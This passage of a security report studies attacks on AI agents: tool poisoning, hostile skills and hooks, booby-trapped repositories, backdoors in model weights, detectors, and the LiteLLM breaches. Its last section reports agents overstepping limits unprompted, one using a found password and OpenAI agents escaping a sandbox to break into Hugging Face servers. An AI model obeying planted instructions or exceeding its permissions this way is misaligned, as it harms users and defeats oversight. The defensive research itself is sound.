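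The few existing results are mixed. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests of CaMeL, messages between agents were the remaining weak point. In *Forget to Improve*, however, provenance scores kept poisoning close to zero between agents that shared memories.

It isn't clear whether a self-copying prompt has ever spread among agents in ordinary use. Chu's list of "production incidents" includes a compromised agent that takes over a company's whole network of agents, but Chu describes what such an agent can do without naming a victim. The worms in OWASP's review of incidents from the third quarter of 2026 spread through software packages rather than through self-copying prompts. A self-copying prompt could also go unnoticed for some time, since each agent would appear to be sending ordinary messages for its user.

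Developers can lower m in the formula by requiring approval before an agent writes to many recipients. Treating messages from other agents as untrusted content should lower p.

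## Can third-party plugins, skills and tool servers be trusted?

A plugin's name, popularity or clean scan is not enough reason to trust it. In tests from 2025 and 2026, hostile plugins and code repositories got agents to do what an attacker wanted at rates from under 1% to 100%. The rate depended largely on which model the agent used and whether the attack needed the model's cooperation. Known real cases include a tool server that secretly copied its users' email to its developer and a large campaign of malicious skills.

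### A plugin can be hostile without hostile code

Unlike an ordinary program's manual, a plugin's documentation can affect what an agent does, because the harness puts it into the context and the model reads it as guidance. An attacker can therefore write a plugin whose code is harmless but whose documentation leads the agent to do damage with its other tools.

Plugins differ in how much they rely on text and how much on code. Skills are mostly text, although they often include example code and scripts. Instruction files for coding agents, such as AGENTS.md, are similar, and anyone who can change a code repository can change its instruction file. MCP tool servers combine text for the model with ordinary code, as do extensions that add an agent to a code editor. A model can refuse to follow hostile text, but it cannot stop a hook, which is only a command that the harness runs.

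### Instructions hidden in a tool description

Hiding instructions in a tool's description is called *tool poisoning*, a term that *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) credits to the security company Invariant Labs.

Suppose the description of the inbox assistant's calendar plugin includes an instruction that all outgoing mail must go through a certain address for security. When the user asks the assistant to email John, the assistant calls the legitimate mail tool with the attacker's address as the recipient. The calendar plugin never runs, so its activity log contains no sign of the attack.

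*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks like this with 353 real tools from 45 real servers. The servers themselves were benign, and the researchers added a poisoned tool to each one's list, gave the model an innocent request and recorded which tool it called. Across 1,348 cases and 20 model configurations, attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed a value in a legitimate call, as in the email example, worked best (46.7%). Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. Most of the attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the hidden text.

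Bare commands from a benchmark for ordinary prompt injection almost never worked when Wang and colleagues moved them into tool descriptions. Unlike a tool result, which is the newest text in the context, a tool description is one of many, so an attacker has to specify when the agent should act and give a plausible reason.

*MCPTox* tested models that are now old, and it counted a tool call as a success without running it. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran the tools. They planted a secret in a file, connected each agent to a legitimate server and a malicious one, and set up a receiver to record any data sent to it. They tried 45 attacks on 18 models through 12 interfaces, 11 of which were agent frameworks (libraries for building harnesses).

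The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid runs, but the secret was confirmed to have reached the receiver in only 2.8%. The lower figure understates the danger because in about half of the successes, the agent called a tool on the attacker's server, which the researchers had programmed to log the call and not forward any data.

| Model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
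| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to attack. That no longer holds in general, since the newest Claude models resisted attacks far better than their predecessors. But Mistral's newer model did worse than its older one, so a newer model isn't always a safer choice. A model can also label text a prompt injection and then follow it anyway, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in four of its ten failures. The test used a fixed set of attacks that weren't adapted to each model.

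The frameworks added little protection. Attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time on nine of the 12 interfaces, and none of the 12 checked tool descriptions for instructions. The rate was lower on Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, mainly because it does not load two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 of the attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four vendors, who rejected all of them.

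Agents may soon encounter poisoned tools without their users installing anything, because WebMCP lets a web page offer tools to a visiting agent. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) found that attacks on how pages register tools still worked 94–100% of the time on newer models. Attacks that used persuasively worded tool descriptions were less effective on newer models than on older ones in three of five tests, and no more effective in the other two.

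### Skills that teach by example

A skill's documentation often contains sample code, which coding agents tend to copy and run. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) hid malicious code in these samples and in configuration templates. They wrote 81 skills, used a model to expand the set to 1,070, and tested them in April on eight combinations of harness and model.

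The headline "bypass rate" of 11.6–33.5% includes cases in which the agent wrote malicious code but never ran it. The agent ran the code in 2.3–27.1% of cases. In Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 2.3%, whereas skills that openly told the agent to do something harmful never worked. Two of the combinations of agent and model crashed or timed out in more than 60% of runs, so their true rates may be higher.

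Only one skill worked on all three models tested in Claude Code. It set Python's package installer to also look for packages at an address the attacker controlled. The change looks like routine set-up and does no immediate harm, but a later installation could fetch the attacker's software.

The harness made a large difference for GLM-4.7, which ran 2.4% of the payloads in Claude Code and 27.1% in OpenHands, a harness that relied on the model's own judgement. Qu and colleagues argue that a well-trained model hardly needs the harness's protection, because only five payloads that Sonnet 4.6 refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands. But Sonnet ran 2.3% of all payloads in Claude Code and 10.7% in OpenHands, so the harness seems to have protected it too. In Claude Code, Sonnet had often written the malicious code without running it.

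In May, *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) described an attack that uses skills containing no code. The skills use ordinary prose to describe a made-up compliance procedure, such as collecting a computer's settings and reporting them to a monitoring office. The agent then writes and runs the malicious program itself.

They combined 12 such skills with 50 harmless tasks and tested them on three models in three harnesses. The agent sent out all the targeted secrets in 28–78% of the data-theft tests, depending on the model and harness. It downloaded and ran an attacker's program in 3–67% of the tests designed to make it do so.

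There is only weak evidence for Liu and colleagues' suggestion that better-aligned models are more vulnerable because they follow compliance rules more faithfully. Of the three models, GPT-5.4 mini leaked the most secrets, but it ran the attacker's program less than half as often as MiniMax-M2.7. Their study also included none of the largest models, and in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests the most resistant models were recent ones from Anthropic.

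Both studies of skills began with the hostile skill already installed, so their rates don't reflect how often an attacker could get someone to install it.

### Why code scanners miss plain language

A conventional scanner looks for known malicious files or for suspicious patterns in code, such as a command that reads passwords and sends them somewhere. SkillScan, a scanner of this kind for agent skills, caught 90.7% of the skills with malicious samples, and only 2.5% got past both the scanner and a model.

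Neither the same scanner nor LLM Guard, which uses trained classifiers as well as patterns, caught any of the skills written in prose. The skills don't contain the names of the functions that would read or send the data, and they have the network address spelled out in words. The malicious program doesn't exist until the agent writes it, after the scan. When an automated rewriting step reintroduced code-like wording into some of the skills, LLM Guard flagged up to a third of them.

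The zero detection rate comes from only 12 skills, which the researchers wrote to avoid such patterns. With a sample that small, the true detection rate for similar skills could be as high as 22% (95% confidence).

A scanner that analyzes meaning could do better, but legitimate skills also include instructions to read settings and contact outside services. As with hostile email, the same sentence can be appropriate in one company and an attack in another, and scanning the skill alone can't determine which it is.

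### A trusted plugin that turns hostile

An attacker can also publish a useful plugin, wait for people to approve it, and add the hostile part in an update. In September, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust*, tested this with hooks:

1. The attacker publishes a plugin with a harmless hook, and the user installs it.
2. A later version adds a hook that runs the attacker's command at some common event, such as the start of a session.
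3. The harness loads the new hook under the approval that the user gave to the old version.
4. The event occurs, and the harness runs the command with the user's privileges.

The researchers found that Claude Code loaded such hooks without notifying the user or asking for confirmation. They tested 40 attacks on seven harnesses with various models, in 1,000 runs total. The attack had its full intended effect in 77.0% of the runs, ranging from 52.5% for Claude Code to 92.5% for the Hermes harness. These rates assume that the user has installed the plugin and receives the update.

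Training the model to resist hostile text does little to stop hooks that run the attacker's command directly. The model can affect whether the triggering event occurs, but the harness then runs the command without the model's involvement. In a separate test with 50 goals in Claude Code, these hooks succeeded 46 times, compared with 28 times for hooks that only gave the model hostile text to act on.

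The direct remedy is for the harness to ask the user to approve each added or changed hook. Li and colleagues report that attacks fall to 0% if new hooks can't inherit the plugin's approval, but that result is guaranteed because the hostile hook never loads in their test. In practice it would load if the user approved it, and in Anthropic's experiment only 13.6% of paid testers rejected a clearly dangerous command.

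### Repositories that attack the agent working on them

A coding agent also takes guidance from the repository it works on, though the repository isn't a plugin. Qu and colleagues found that when Google's Gemini CLI ran unattended, as it does on servers that build and test software, it automatically trusted the repository's folder. A settings file in the repository could therefore approve commands in advance. Google confirmed the flaw.

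Malicious code can also be in the project itself. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) describes an automated method for planting it there. The method first monitors the target agent during an ordinary task on a clean repository to learn which code the task will run. A second model then ranks locations in that code by how suspicious they would look to a security reviewer, and the method plants the malicious code in the least suspicious ones. If the agent detects it, the method uses the agent's reasoning to improve the disguise and tries again.

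The attack succeeded in 384 of 536 cases (71.6%). Against Claude Code with Opus 4.8, it stole data in 14 of 34 repositories and planted a backdoor in all 34. Against an agent running DeepSeek's V4-Flash, the full method stole data 76.5% of the time, compared with 2.9% for a simpler version that planted the code at random and made one attempt.

The 71.6% success rate allows for repeated attempts, with about ten trials for every success. Replays of successful attacks are a better guide to the risk from an attacker who can't practise on the victim's model. When Yang and colleagues ran the 384 successful repositories against the newer Opus 5 in Claude Code, 25.5% still worked. Switching models within the same harness changed the average success rate by 22–31 percentage points, while switching harnesses with the same model changed it by at most 9.

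### Malicious plugins found in circulation

The best-documented case is postmark-mcp, a tool server that let agents send email through the Postmark service. According to Koi Security, which discovered the attack, a developer copied the code from Postmark's official project and published it under the same name on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, added one line of code that sent the developer a hidden copy of every email. The developer later deleted the package.

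ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of 1,643 downloads, and SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* gives 1,500 a week. Neither figure is a count of victims, because one user can download a package several times and the earlier versions were harmless. Koi Security writes of thousands of stolen emails, but the download figures can't confirm this. In this case, the tool's code stole emails without deceiving the model, which called the right tool with the right values.

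The July 2025 attack on the Amazon Q extension used a text prompt instead. An attacker got instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant for Visual Studio Code. Amazon said a syntax error had stopped the prompt from running, and replaced the release. Users who had made sure to choose the genuine publisher still received the hostile version.

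The largest known campaign, ClawHavoc, targeted the skill marketplace for the personal agent OpenClaw in early 2026. Liu and colleagues describe malicious skills that stole cloud credentials and took over developers' working environments, and cite a Koi Security report that counted 341 of them. This is good evidence that criminals consider marketplaces worth attacking, but the count doesn't show how many people installed a malicious skill or what they lost.

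### Which remedy closes which route?

| Remedy | Hidden instructions in a description | Hostile update | Malicious marketplace entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Catches some | Catches some, if it covers every version | Catches most malicious code, little hostile prose |
| Signing | No help if the publisher is hostile | Stops updates from anyone without the publisher's key | Stops impersonation |
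| Pinning a version | No help if the pinned version is hostile | Stops it for local plugins | No help if the pinned version is hostile |
| Marketplace review | Depends on the reviewer | Works only if it covers every version | Depends on the reviewer |

*Scanning* takes little effort but misses many attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that searches tool descriptions for suspicious patterns. It rejected 20 of their 45 attacks and 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. At those rates, in a marketplace of 100,000 tools where 1% are hostile, the scanner would catch about 440 hostile tools, miss about 560, and flag about 7,100 harmless ones. About 94% of its alarms would be false, so somebody would still have to review them.

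Scanners also struggled with the hostile hooks, which do contain code. Microsoft Defender detected none of the 40. Two sets of rules, one written specifically for hooks, together detected 21, with no false alarms on 40 harmless plugins.

*Signing* a plugin cryptographically lets others check who published it and whether anyone has altered it since. A marketplace that tied the Postmark name to the company's key could have rejected the copy. But a malicious publisher can sign a plugin too, and an attacker who breaks into a publisher's release process may be able to get a valid signature.

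A signed description can also contain text that the model receives but the user's approval screen doesn't show, as *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out. It is unclear how often models act on such text. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, attacks based on Unicode encoding failed in all 209 runs. Harness developers can still fix the approval screen so that it shows users exactly what the model will read.

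*Pinning* keeps a plugin at the version the user approved. It would have protected anyone who stayed on version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp. But it also holds back security fixes, and it can't prevent code changes on somebody else's server. For remote servers, a harness could store the approved tool descriptions and ask the user again if they change. None of the 12 interfaces that Shaikh and Montaruli examined does this. The check also wouldn't detect a change in what the server does with the data it receives.

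Marketplace review could in principle address all three routes, but the volume is a serious obstacle. In March 2026, the SkillsMP marketplace had more than 631,000 skills and no mandatory security review. One person spending five minutes on each would need about 29 years of full-time work, and would have to start again with every round of updates.

Several models could share the work of reviewing skills. When Qu and colleagues tested three models in Claude Code, each model wrote or ran the malicious code from 13.5–20.5% of the poisoned skills, but only 1.6% of the skills succeeded against all three. This suggests that a panel of models would catch more than any single model. However, the test measured how the models behaved as agents, not as reviewers, and it didn't measure how many harmless skills a panel would reject.

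Even if a hostile plugin passes review, limits on what it may do still apply. In the tests of hostile hooks, attacks that hijacked computing resources succeeded 93.4% of the time, averaged across the harnesses. Attacks that needed continuing contact with an outside server succeeded 41.7% of the time, partly because some harnesses restricted network access.

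## Can downloaded model weights and AI software packages be trusted?

A download can be malicious even when it comes from the official source. In 2026, attackers twice inserted credential-stealing code into releases of LiteLLM, a library that many AI applications use. The project's own release system had signed one of those releases. Model files on public repositories have also contained code that runs when someone opens them. Backdoors in the weights themselves are harder to detect, but almost everything known about them comes from experiments.

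### Weights files that run code

Model weights are numbers, but loading a file of them can run an attacker's code if the file was saved with *pickle*. Pickle is the Python programming language's built-in way to save objects, and many developers have used it for weights. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, which can include calling a function with chosen inputs. Python needs this to restore complicated objects, but an attacker can write a file that calls a function for running commands on the computer. The commands run while the file is loading, before the user has asked the model anything.

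Safer formats leave out the instructions. A safetensors file has a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program only copies the numbers into memory, so an attacker can't use the weights file to run code. However, some models also come with separate Python code that the user has to run.

Researchers have repeatedly found malicious pickle files on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. *ShadowPickle* (2026) cites a 2024 report of over 100 malicious models there, and *PickleBall* (2025), which presents a safer way to load pickle files, cites a report of models with a silent backdoor aimed at data scientists. These reports show that people uploaded dangerous files, but not how many users loaded them. Some of the files may also have been researchers' own tests.

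Hugging Face scans uploads for dangerous pickle instructions, using lists of what to allow and what to flag. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) points out that such lists are never complete, so an attacker can look for a dangerous function that nobody has listed. A 2025 report cited in *ShadowPickle* describes another way to evade detection, using broken pickle files. Python runs a pickle file's instructions as it reads them, so a malicious instruction near the start can run before Python reaches the error. A scanner that gives up on a damaged file would miss that instruction.

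### How a backdoor gets into the weights

Converting a file to a safer format doesn't change the model's weights, which can themselves contain a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that the model learns this kind of backdoor in training. The file contains no malicious code for a malware scanner to detect.

An attacker can install a backdoor by *fine-tuning* a model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The attacker could take a popular open model, fine-tune it and publish the result as an improved version. *SilentCall* (2026) demonstrates this on an agent, using training pairs of conversations that are identical except that one has a 2026 date in the system prompt and an extra tool call that sends data out. The model learns to make the call when the system prompt has a 2026 date. Its reply to the user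 is the same either way, and a tester who left the date at 2025 would see nothing wrong.

The other way is to poison the data that a developer collects for training. The attacker needs no access to the model and only has to publish text that ends up in the training set. The developer then unknowingly trains the backdoor into the model.

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays roughly the same as models and their training data grow. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch,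 with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The main runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

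The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The study has important limits. A model that outputs gibberish in response to a rare phrase is a nuisance rather than a security breach, and the researchers chose this effect partly because it is easy to measure right after the first stage of training. Commercial developers then put a model through several more stages, and the study didn't test whether the backdoor would survive them. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest models in use are also far bigger than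 13 billion parameters.

### Could an outsider get 250 documents into the training data?

The study put its poisoned documents directly into the training set. A real attacker would have to publish them and hope that they got through the developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for one method, posting comments on other people's web pages. They simulated the comments on archived pages rather than posting any. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

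P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At about this rate, an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 comments into the data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need to place only about 6,300 comments (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)).

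But 250 comments contain far less text than Souly's 250 documents. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf's tests, this removed the poison from gibberish attacks, but about two-thirds of false claims written in natural language survived.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on comments that favoured one company over its rival, such as Airbus over Boeing or the reverse. The bias was clear after the first stage of training but shrank after fine-tuning on clean data. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

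### From gibberish to commands

A year after the 250-document study, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a far more dangerous effect in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that works through a command line. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can change that script at any time, so one backdoor could serve many purposes.

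The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software change, and stated as fact that the trigger calls for this command. They worked much better than sample conversations in which an assistant ran the command. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean data can overwrite a learned response without correcting a false belief.

The first kind of trigger was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to plant where the agent reads it. The second was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on the computers of a company that works with Anthropic. The table shows how often an agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned.

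| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, and almost never produced the command without the trigger.

This answers the main doubt about the 2025 study by showing that a backdoor can survive the rest of a realistic training process. But it took much more poison, about 500,000 documents at the 0.1% rate. With 2,500 documents, the largest model produced the command for only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries at each, and that figure comes from a single training run. At Graf's survival rates, an attacker would need to place about 63,000 comments to get 2,500 into the data, and more than 12 million to get 500,000, though there are other routes besides comments. The low-dose test also used the rare string,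 and nobody has reported how well the more effective file-path trigger works at that dose.

It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. The backdoor grew stronger with model size in Hu's tests, while Graf's bias faded more in larger models. But Hu tested a fixed command and Graf a mild preference, and neither tested models above 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect commercial-scale models to be at least as vulnerable, but this is extrapolation.

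Triggers can also be much less obvious than a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier research in which the trigger was a set of short strings spread over a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. If fine-tuning is the trigger, a company could test a downloaded model thoroughly, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model for its own work.

### What detectors can find

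Microsoft's scanner, published in February 2026, is among the most practical methods so far, because it doesn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that installed the backdoor:

1. The scanner prompts the model with the special markers from its chat format, which can make it output fragments of those examples.
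2. It searches the fragments for strings that might be a trigger.
3. It tests each string for signs of a backdoor, such as the model concentrating on the string regardless of the rest of the prompt, or its output becoming almost fixed.
4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the behaviour.

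*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% (95% confidence).

The scanner does less well when the harmful output varies, as it would if a coding model added a different security flaw to each program. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor. It needs the model's weights, so a customer who rents a model over the internet can't use it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scanner called BAIT that needs only the probabilities a model gives for each next token. An attacker can weaken BAIT by training the model on many harmless replies that contain parts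 of the output the backdoor is meant to produce.

In November, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) went further, describing a method that looks for the trigger without running the model. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic calculated from the weights. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. But when Khilar trained backdoored models to evade the method, the trigger no longer ranked first overall. The method might therefore miss a backdoor planted by an attacker who knows how it works.

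Another approach is to compare a suspect model with the original, as *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) does in part of its analysis. This suits cases where someone has altered a well-known model and republished it. It can't help if the original developer trained on poisoned data, because then no clean version exists.

Some tools find phrases close to the trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a public test model that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with a special deployment marker. The method's top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the behaviour, but they could still help an investigator decide where to look.

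A company can also check prompts while the model is in use. *LoRAScan* (2026) does this for adapters, which are small files of extra weights that modify a larger model. On known attacks from a public benchmark, it rejected 98.49% of the prompts that contained a trigger and accepted 96.59% of the clean ones. At that rate, it would block about one clean prompt in 30, which is a lot for an agent that makes hundreds of calls a day.

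Methods that read a model's internal activity can detect an active backdoor without identifying its trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, simple classifiers scored above 99% on a standard measure when detecting that test models were about to misbehave. The researchers had built the backdoors into those models, so the method is less certain to work on a backdoor that an attacker designed to evade detection.

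### The library that holds the keys

Attackers have had more visible success with the software around the model. LiteLLM is a *gateway*, a program that passes an application's requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Developers don't have to write separate code for each service, but one program then stores the keys to all of them. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* puts LiteLLM's downloads at over 95 million a month.

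A thief with those keys can run models at the owner's expense. Clark (2026) writes in *CVE-2026-42208*, an analysis for the security company Sysdig, that a single stored entry often holds an OpenAI key with a five-figure monthly spending limit, an Anthropic key with administrator rights and a login for Amazon's cloud. The gateway also handles prompts and replies, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*, so a break-in could expose confidential documents too.

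The flaw Clark describes was an ordinary SQL injection. When a program sent LiteLLM a key, the gateway inserted it directly into a database query before checking whether it was valid. Anyone who could reach the gateway could therefore read the database by sending a specially written key. A parameterised query fixed the problem.

LiteLLM's maintainers published a notice about the flaw on 20 April 2026, and GitHub's global database of security advisories listed it on 24 April. Sysdig saw the first attack 36 hours and seven minutes after that listing, more than five days after the maintainers' notice. Many companies get their warnings from the global database, so the 36-hour figure is a fair measure of how long they had to react.

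The attacker went straight for the three database tables with the most valuable secrets and knew how LiteLLM names them, which suggests preparation. The incident shows that attackers deliberately target AI gateways, but Clark says this is not a confirmed compromise and saw no sign that anyone used a stolen key afterwards.

### Two tampered releases

The month before, attackers had put malicious code into LiteLLM itself. The attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran on their own code. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* reconstructs the steps:

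1. The attackers published a malicious version of Trivy.
2. LiteLLM's build system, which always installed the newest version without checking it, downloaded and ran this one.
3. The malicious scanner stole the passwords and tokens stored in the build system.
4. The attackers used them to publish their own versions of LiteLLM.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms that versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, published on 24 March, contained a program that collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to an outside server. The attackers uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and left the source code on GitHub unchanged, so a customer who reviewed that code would not have found the program.

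PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes, according to Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates*. The damage is harder to establish. *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, says the attack affected over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. Those numbers seem to measure exposure to the malicious code, so many of the organisations may have lost nothing.

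LiteLLM then rebuilt its release system with isolated environments and stronger checks, and began signing the ready-to-run images of its gateway. There was another malicious release on 21 October. LiteLLM (2026) reports that its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" version 1.107.0 with malware that steals credentials and lets an attacker run further code. The malicious version also went out as an image, whereas in March customers who ran the official image had been safe.

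Besides LiteLLM, attackers have reached Mistral's official Python library, which developers use to call the company's models. In May, a campaign planted malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including this one.

### Are backdoored weights rare, or does nobody see them?

The evidence for these dangers is uneven. Malicious packages have reached real users, and people have found malicious model files on a public repository. But in all the studies of backdoored weights described above, researchers had poisoned the models.

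Backdoored weights may be rare, because criminals have easier options. Someone who can persuade a company to install a malicious package can steal the company's keys within minutes. A backdoor in the weights requires training a model, getting the right victim to use it, and waiting for the trigger. The backdoor also does little unless the model can act through tools, and tool use only became common recently.

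Backdoored models may also go unnoticed because they pass ordinary tests, as Hu's did. If one did run a malicious command, investigators might blame a prompt injection or an ordinary model error, and few would think to examine the weights. The available scanners work best on fixed triggers and fixed outputs, which a capable attacker could avoid using.

The lack of known cases probably means that ordinary criminals rarely plant backdoors in models, since stolen keys bring quick returns and were what the LiteLLM attackers went after. It is much weaker evidence about a state intelligence service, which could wait years for one valuable target. Scanning the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and publishing the results would help, although a clean result would only rule out the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find.

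### Why a valid signature doesn't mean a clean model

As with plugins, a signature lets users check who published a file and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the file was safe when the publisher signed it.

LiteLLM's October release shows the problem with software, and it is worse with weights because nobody can yet read them the way an expert can inspect signed code. Suppose a developer unknowingly trains a model on 250 poisoned documents and then signs it. The signature is valid and nobody has altered the file, but the model contains a backdoor.

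A *provenance record* documents how something was made, which for a package includes the source code and the system that built it. Such a record could have exposed the March releases, which didn't come from LiteLLM's official build system, if users or their tools had checked it. It would have helped less in October, when the official system built the malware.

A model's provenance record would list its training data, its base model and any later fine-tuning. This would help a company avoid models of unknown origin and identify which ones to withdraw if a dataset turned out to be poisoned. But an accurate record that a model was trained on billions of web pages doesn't show that those pages were safe.

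Pinning versions would have prevented much of the harm in March. The official LiteLLM image was unaffected because it used pinned components, and the attackers got in because the build system hadn't pinned Trivy. The strictest form of pinning also checks the file's fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, so a replaced file is rejected. The same method works for weights, but it only guarantees that the user gets the same model each time, including any backdoor.

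Pinning can also preserve an old flaw. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier, or to move to a later verified release. Version 1.82.6 had no malware, but both it and 1.83.0, the first release from the rebuilt system, had the SQL injection flaw that attackers tried to exploit a month later. Waiting a week before installing any update would have avoided the malicious releases, which were quickly withdrawn, but it would have left the SQL flaw unpatched when attackers first tried to exploit it. A better rule is to delay routine updates and install security fixes immediately.

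None of these checks can certify that a download is clean, so what the download can reach also matters. Clark advises companies to keep gateways off the public internet and watch their bills for unfamiliar use. For backdoored agents, Hu and colleagues recommend the same sandboxes and action checks that limit hijacking, because these work regardless of what triggers the backdoor.

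## Do agents breach security when nobody attacks them?

Agents do breach security when nobody attacks them. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company and a government agency while working on tasks OpenAI had set them, and no outsider told them to. Most published cases come from training or testing, often without the safeguards of a commercial product, so they are better evidence of what agents can do than of how often a customer's agent will do it.

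### Overstepping, hijacking and error

OWASP lists this concern as "rogue agents", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* paraphrases as compromised or misaligned agents that act maliciously while appearing legitimate. The term covers both agents that an attacker has compromised and misaligned agents, which depart from what their developer or user wants without any attacker. A misaligned agent may not be malicious in any ordinary sense.

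Suppose the user asks the inbox assistant to find a contract, and the contract is in a colleague's folder that the assistant can't open. The assistant finds the colleague's password in an old email, logs in and fetches the contract. It is still pursuing the user's goal, not one supplied by an outsider as in a hijacking.

Mistakes are harder to separate from overstepping, because an agent that misreads its permissions also exceeds them. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes an agent that destroyed users' data after misinterpreting their instructions and its permissions. The clearest sign of overstepping is that the agent carried on after running into a restriction or writing in its reasoning that it might lack permission.

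An owner usually can't tell from the outcome alone why an agent breached security. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that investigators get activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, so they can distinguish a misunderstood request from a prompt injection or a problem in the model's training.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. But the agents found a way to leave each other messages through a shared internal service, and then a way onto the internet.

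Some of them went to Hugging Face, the model repository, looking for help with their tasks. OpenAI reports that between 10 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data.

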